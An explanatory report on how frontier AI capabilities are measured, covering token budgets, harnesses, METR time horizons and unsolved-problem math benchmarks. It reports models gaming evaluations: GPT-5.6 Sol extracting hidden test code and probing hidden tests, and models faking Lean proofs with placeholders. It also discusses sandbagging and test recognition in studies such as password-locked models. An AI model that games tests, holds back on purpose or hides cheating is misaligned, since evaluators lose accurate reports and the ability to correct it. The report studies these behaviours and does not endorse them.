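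In data on cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can lower a model's measured time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the leading models' estimated 80% time horizon on short cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a tester's choice of budget can change both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving.

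Other tests show that more tokens don't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending, though unevenly across models. On a defensive test, where an agent investigates security records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with less spending than some other models. Finding the right evidence seems to have mattered more on that test than the budget.

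A model that keeps running out of tokens may not do better with more, so evaluators have to raise the limit to find out. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model called Flash-Next passed only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. It usually failed because it used them all before writing anything. With the limit doubled, it passed 32 of 62 runs. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the anonymous Model E hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but a much higher limit made almost no difference to its success rate.

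### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The harness can matter more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of its two harnesses. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below reflect both the share of games solved and how the number of moves the model made compares with the number people needed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
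|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The main difference between the harnesses is what Astra can remember. OpenAI explained the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly with the official harness. Sol wrote out private reasoning before each move, and the harness then deleted it. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol lost its record of early moves.

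OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and summarised a long history, which is called compaction, instead of losing the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses the same two features. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time, apparently because Astra kept its earlier reasoning and didn't have to repeat it.

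The effort setting hardly affects scores with the adapter but affects them a great deal with the Standard harness, although low effort scored worse than none there. ARC Prize's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, bases each score on a single run, so the odd result at low effort could be chance. For the same reason, the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% shouldn't count as evidence that maximum effort is worse than high.

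People disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. ARC Prize has defended the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same plain interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to manage its own notes. OpenAI replies that its models are trained to keep their reasoning and that its own products let them do so. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepts OpenAI's argument. He objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but thinks it is fair to use general settings that are open to every customer. He admits that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, and asks for clear reporting of the settings and costs.

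Good evidence supports Chollet's distinction. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its builders' knowledge of one game. OpenAI's two settings contain no such knowledge, and Astra's high scores came from games that ARC Prize keeps private.

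The adapter score of 99.9% is the better guide for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's standard features. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing companies, though giving every model the same interface isn't perfectly fair if one company's models depend more on retained reasoning than another's. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His evidence is that Astra used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels in the adapter runs. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That is true, but any developer can assemble the same system from documented features.

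TNW also reports a similarly large gain for a model not made by OpenAI. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

### What one workday of elicitation can show

Most outside testers have less time for a model than its developer does. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, published *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models*. METR's staff spent about one workday per model adjusting prompts and scaffolds, less than they had spent on some earlier models. They ran each of the six models eight times on 131 tasks, mostly in software, and gave a score of zero to runs that involved cheating.

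The strongest model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, had a 50% time horizon of about 31 minutes, with a confidence interval of 13 to 64 minutes. METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about level with the leading models of late 2024. That comparison depends on the quality of the elicitation for each model. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes, so a few more days of work on DeepSeek's scaffold could have put R1 ahead.

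The token budget was probably not the main problem. METR allowed the two versions of R1 8 million tokens per run and the other models 2 million. It plotted time horizon against tokens used, and expected more tokens to make a substantial difference only for Qwen2.5-72B, whose unreliable connection had prevented longer runs. METR had no similar curve for elicitation time, and said that another scaffold might work much better. Testers can estimate the benefit of more tokens from runs they already have, but they have to do more scaffold design to learn how much it would help.

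### Models that hold back or recognise a test

METR also warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", which means a model deliberately doing worse than it can. None of the remedies so far deals with this well. If a model holds back on every attempt, a hundred attempts fail for the same reason as one, and the budget curve is as flat as for a model that lacks the ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden skills could be recovered. They trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good answers was often enough to restore full performance without the password. It sometimes unlocked other skills, including ones behind different passwords. When the researchers could score answers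 but had no good ones to show the model, reinforcement learning still often recovered the hidden skills.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later experiment from UK AISI, gave testers a harder task. One team prepared five models, only some of which concealed an ability, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. Prompting often failed to bring out the hidden ability, while fine-tuning on a single correct example consistently did. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been concealing an ability.

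That last problem is less serious for a tester who only wants to know what a model could do, since the higher score is what matters for risk. The other limits are harder to get around. Fine-tuning requires more access than many outsiders have, and someone must supply correct answers or a way to mark them. Reinforcement learning also needs an occasional success to reward, so it would not work on a model that held back on every attempt. In both experiments, researchers had trained the models to hold back, and a model that learned to do so during its ordinary training might respond differently to the same treatment.

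Taking many samples from a model can't replace fine-tuning it here. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k describes a model as it stands, and neither predicts nor limits how well it will do after more training. A model with a pass@100 of zero could therefore still have a skill that a little fine-tuning would bring out.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes these results harder to interpret. Its measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. A model that recognises a test might try harder or behave more carefully. But recognising a test would also give it a way to tell when to underperform, which it needs in order to do so selectively. A low score on a dangerous task might then be weak evidence of how the model would act for a real user.

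Researchers usually look for this awareness in the chain of thought, where a model may write that a task seems artificial. This method misses any recognition the model doesn't write down, so the 20.6% could be an underestimate. Testers can remove obvious clues, such as invented company names or oddly convenient files, and build tasks from records of real use. These changes should make tests harder to recognise, but a model that stops mentioning the test may still recognise it.

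## Long tasks measured against human working time

Scores on different benchmarks have no common scale. Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than the exams it replaced, but nobody can say how many times harder. METR, a non-profit, instead rates each task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. GPT-2, released in 2019, could handle tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could handle tasks that take about three hours. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-5's tasks were 5,400 times "harder" in this sense.

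Many people outside AI research follow METR's chart of these horizons. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. Many of these investors probably draw stronger conclusions from the hours on the chart than METR does.

### From human times to a curve

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task, asking them to finish as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, times of two and eight hours give four hours instead of five. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses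 expert estimates or the time its own testers took when checking the task.

The model then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks. They then launch six independent runs of each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. A program marks the results. Staff also search the runs for cheating, partly with keyword searches and language models, and several people review anything suspicious. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

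Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope, β, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten to twenty.

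A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A tester can't make a long task by stringing short ones together, because METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

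### Two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite of 170 tasks. These two figures determine the slope, β. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41. Each time the human working time doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third.

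With that slope, the formula gives Opus 4.5's chances on other lengths of task.

| Human working time | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

This curve is shallow, and extrapolating it to 99% success shrinks the horizon to about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the extrapolation shows that a five-hour horizon is little assurance of reliability.

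Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A programmer with good automatic tests might give Opus 4.5 a five-hour job, since the tests will catch a failed attempt and it wastes only a little money. For someone who can't easily check the work, the 80% horizon of 27 minutes is more relevant, and even at that length one task in five fails. The Decoder notes that older models had about the same 80% horizon, although the 50% figure was a record, so anyone who needed dependable results on short tasks would have noticed less improvement than the record suggested. Over the whole series, though, METR finds very similar trends at both levels.

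A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the failures. A user who learned which jobs the model always gets right could trust it with some jobs longer than its 80% horizon.

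### The series up to spring 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that update, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) published with its data. The last row comes from Lee's April article. Between the two, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current figures for the earlier models may differ somewhat.

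| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

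The growth is far too large for measurement error to explain, but its speed is less certain. Across the full series from 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. For models since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. The two suites covered mostly the same models, so much of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and considers the new suite better overall.

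METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes were within the confidence intervals, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference for the three models that METR tested both ways.

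*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the related complaint that METR doesn't test models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that programmers actually use. The paper credits those tools with much of the practical improvement during 2025. METR's method page now lists both among the scaffolds it chooses from, so the complaint may apply mainly to older results.

The measurements have surprised even people close to them. When Opus 4.5 still had the longest 50% horizon on the chart, a METR staff member forecast that the longest at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, which already assumed faster growth than the long-run trend. A month later, the forecaster published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

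### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. If the model completes nearly every task, many different curves fit the results about equally well, and some of them cross 50% far beyond the longest task. This is why Claude Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure is probably from before the March correction.

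The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the hardest take people about 30 hours. One is to write a control program that keeps a four-wheeled robot on a curved path while its wheels slip. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. A wrong estimate puts a task in the wrong place on the time axis, and there are few other long tasks to offset the error. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

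Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month off work to try it. If only the quickest people finish such a task, the average of successful times will also understate how long it takes most professionals.

Researchers ran into the same problem in September 2026 when they tried to estimate GPT-6 Astra's horizon without a chain of thought. That horizon matters for safety because people can't read planning that a model never writes down. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks they used. Fitting the usual curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a 50% horizon of about 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task.

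They then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This cut the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. One critic objected that nothing in the data justified assuming complete failure on longer tasks. The objection seems right, since the lower estimate depends mostly on that assumption. The evidence for improvement is better than the evidence for any particular horizon. Astra scored at least as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Its horizon on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds on a number puzzle to more than two hours on a test of monitoring another AI's actions, so any single figure would hide wide variation between tasks.

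### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, and got three very different results. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent harness.

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, without solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. DeepSeek's engineers encountered the same kind of behavior, known as reward hacking, during training.

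The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

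None of the three ways of scoring the cheating runs answers METR's question. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have done the tasks honestly, when it may just have found an easier way. That would make 11.3 hours too low, though any cheating that the reviewers missed would push the figure up. Counting them as successes measures how well Sol finds holes in tests, which is a real and rather worrying skill but doesn't show whether Sol can write the software. Sol also cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about its limits, so discarding the runs left METR with almost no data for estimating the top of the curve.

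The lowest figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is plausible, but without a robust measurement of its own, METR relied partly on the developer's numbers.

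A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Fixing the tasks and rerunning them would give better evidence than any rule for scoring the bad runs. METR did some of this in January, when it rewrote or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. It also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so stating the rules more clearly might help. Stronger models will probably find loopholes that nobody noticed when testing weaker ones.

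METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that testers would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a future model seemed to cheat much less, it might be more honest or only better at hiding its cheating. Testers would count hidden cheating as success, which would raise the model's measured time horizon.

### Work-week tasks and questions of judgement

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It reports on how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

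*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier series reasonably well. The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for Astra in September would mean one doubling about every four months, though the two estimates come from different sets of tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, but the January change of tasks moved the trend so much that this difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

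Models did much worse on the tasks that needed judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

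The philosophy result is easier to interpret because people did the same task. Judging the other result properly would require knowing how often METR's staff find a human colleague's first proposal useful, since most ideas for a new test are probably not very good. Still, one might have expected a model that can finish a week of programming to produce at least one usable idea. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

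A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked. Developers may wait months to find out whether a new research direction was worth taking, so the models may have had much less useful training in choosing what to do than in doing it. If so, their time horizons on programming tasks could keep growing quickly while their judgement improves at a different rate.

### Long chains of steps

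AISI tests long tasks differently, using a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Testers can count how many steps a model completes, which shows partial progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide. They also don't need to convert the result into human hours, though the score then applies only to that scenario.

Long chains are hard to complete because small failure rates compound. If every step depends on the one before and the model can't fix mistakes, a 95% chance of success at each step means it would finish all 32 steps in about 19% of attempts, compared with 72% if the chance were 99%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability if testers record only complete attacks. Real agents can often notice an error and try something else, so this calculation doesn't describe them exactly, and recovering from errors may matter as much as avoiding them.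 Recovery also uses tokens, so a small token budget could stop a model partway, as it did on some of AISI's shorter cyber tasks.

### How much the clean tasks overstate

The most common objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR's original paper raised much of this objection itself, in a list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the work can be. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone else. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes.

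METR found in its original study that models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that their success dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to maintainers.

The human times are another reason for caution, because METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, perhaps by as much as ten times, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the difference is tenfold, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to a little over an hour of that person's work.

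An error like this would affect the trend less. If every human time were ten times too long, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if the size of the error, as a factor, varied with task length. That could well happen, since knowing a project may save a larger share of the time on a week's work than on a ten-minute fix.

Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. He objects to the tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people who supplied the human times. Most of METR's professionals did attend highly ranked universities, but if they work faster than ordinary programmers, their times understate the models' horizons. His criticism weakens the hours on the chart more than it weakens comparisons between models, because all the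 models are measured against the same tasks and human times.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects measuring their difficulty by human time. One of his examples is a payment-processing program that has a 3,000-word specification and takes experts nearly 24 hours to write. GPT-5's results give him some support. If it always succeeds at a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails at another third, human time leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for a model. Human time is still a rough guide over a wide range, since models that fail half the two-hour tasks rarely fail one-minute tasks.

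METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

Inside AI companies the gap is already large. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real internal work, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI.

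## Problems whose answers nobody knew

The hardest tasks in METR's January suite take people about 30 hours. Nobody can time an unsolved mathematics problem this way, because nobody has finished it. Such problems are still useful tests because they have no answer key that could leak into training data, and a correct solution is valuable whatever it shows about the model. By contrast, the 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 comes from problems whose authors already knew the answers.

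The lack of an answer key also makes results harder to judge. Experts may need months to check a long proof, and a failure is even less informative than usual because the problem may be impossible as stated. Companies also tend to announce successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Ten solved problems are much more impressive if a model tried twelve than if it tried ten thousand.

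OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented arguments from its model Astra. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the machine-checked proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many.

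### Solutions that already existed

An earlier OpenAI claim turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president of science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996.

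Bloom objected almost at once, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was still useful, because relevant papers are often scattered and use different terms for the same idea, but it takes a different ability from inventing a proof.

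Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini similarly found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that solved Erdős problem 1089, apparently without the author realising it. Testing a model on an apparently unsolved problem therefore rules out a memorised answer only if no answer exists anywhere. A model could reproduce a forgotten proof from its training data without its developer knowing. This is less likely with famous problems, because specialists who have worked on them for decades would probably have noticed a solution.

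AI systems have since solved some famous problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Bloom had criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress because many of its problems are obscure and easy, but he and Adamczewski call this result and two others a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful research.

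### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Epoch AI and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to count failures as well as successes. Bloom chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from a set of 652 open ones. He included a problem only if a person who solved it could expect to publish in a high-level journal. The final list had 68 conjectures, all open as of August 2026, and each model had to prove or disprove every one.

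A model got one attempt at each conjecture, without human help and with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could run code, use algebra software and delegate work to copies of itself. It had no internet connection but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch's staff then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. The table combines these attempts with the benchmark run.

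| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra's score was not luck, because it solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300. Without the repeated attempts, luck could have explained a difference as small as two successes to none on 68 problems. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the budget seems to have limited Astra's score more than chance did.

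All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computation, including roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Counting failed attempts, the first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each, though Epoch didn't plan the extra attempts to find solutions as cheaply as possible. A company could truthfully have announced that its model had settled a 95-year-old question for $405 without mentioning the rest of the spending.

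That question is problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. Take a set of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7. How small can the largest number be? Repeated doubling (1, 2, 4, 8) always gives a valid set, but other sets of the same size can have a slightly smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that with n numbers, the largest could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's had brought that fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as you like if the set is large enough, though the proof doesn't give the size needed.

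This solution doesn't count towards Astra's 3% because of a budgeting mistake. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch measured spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch later recalculated the costs and gave credit only for solutions within the limit. Astra had disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but the disproof cost $405, which was over budget.

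The correction may be slightly unfair to Astra. The model had a tool for checking how much money it had left, and when it had actually spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 remaining. It might have worked differently if it had seen the correct figure.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which also tracks solutions from elsewhere, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the several hundred manuscripts OpenAI released that month. The 17 include work by anyone, with any number of attempts and any budget, so they don't amount to a benchmark score of 25%. But Bloom had fixed the list in advance, so nobody could leave out the problems that proved too hard.

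### What a proof checker can settle

Epoch accepts only proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Models can look for ways around such a check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. A model might redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or put a placeholder where the hard step should be. Epoch therefore uses a second program, Comparator, which checks that the proof is of exactly the right statement and uses only the standard axioms, and runs everything through the kernel again on a separate system.

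A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. In an earlier experiment that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, an AI agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of the nine depended on the meaning of "density", a measure of how common certain numbers are. The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean had checked the logic correctly, but mathematicians had to decide what Erdős had meant. They must also judge whether a result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out.

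Requiring a Lean proof can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The prose version could cite a deep theorem, but Lean's library didn't contain it, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it. A model might find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and then use up its $300 budget before it could write the argument in Lean.

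Human referees avoid this problem but take far more work. For the second round of First Proof, a test with problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Referees can also judge originality and clarity, but someone has to organise the review again for each new model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on the company's attempts at the first-round problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

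### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 AI helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller formulated in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that take one point to another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible in a small region around any point. Keller conjectured that the map must then also be reversible as a whole.

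Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that his announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* explains that the result also disproves the conjecture in all higher dimensions.

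The map was easy to check. Anyone can multiply out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then show that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it can't be reversed. Independent checkers did the algebra with ordinary software within hours, according to joseluischavezcalva's *Counterexample Machines*. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle, and a verification in Lean, another proof checker, also appeared within a day.

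There is therefore little doubt about the result, but Claude's contribution is harder to measure. *Counterexample Machines* describes a single evening's work in which Alpöge directed the model. Adamczewski and Bloom list this discovery among those whose prompts remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how far an expert's suggestions narrowed the search. The discovery is good evidence of what a skilled mathematician can do with Claude, but less so of what Claude could do alone.

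### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A real fluid can't speed up without limit, so if the equations allow it, they stop describing the fluid properly at that point.

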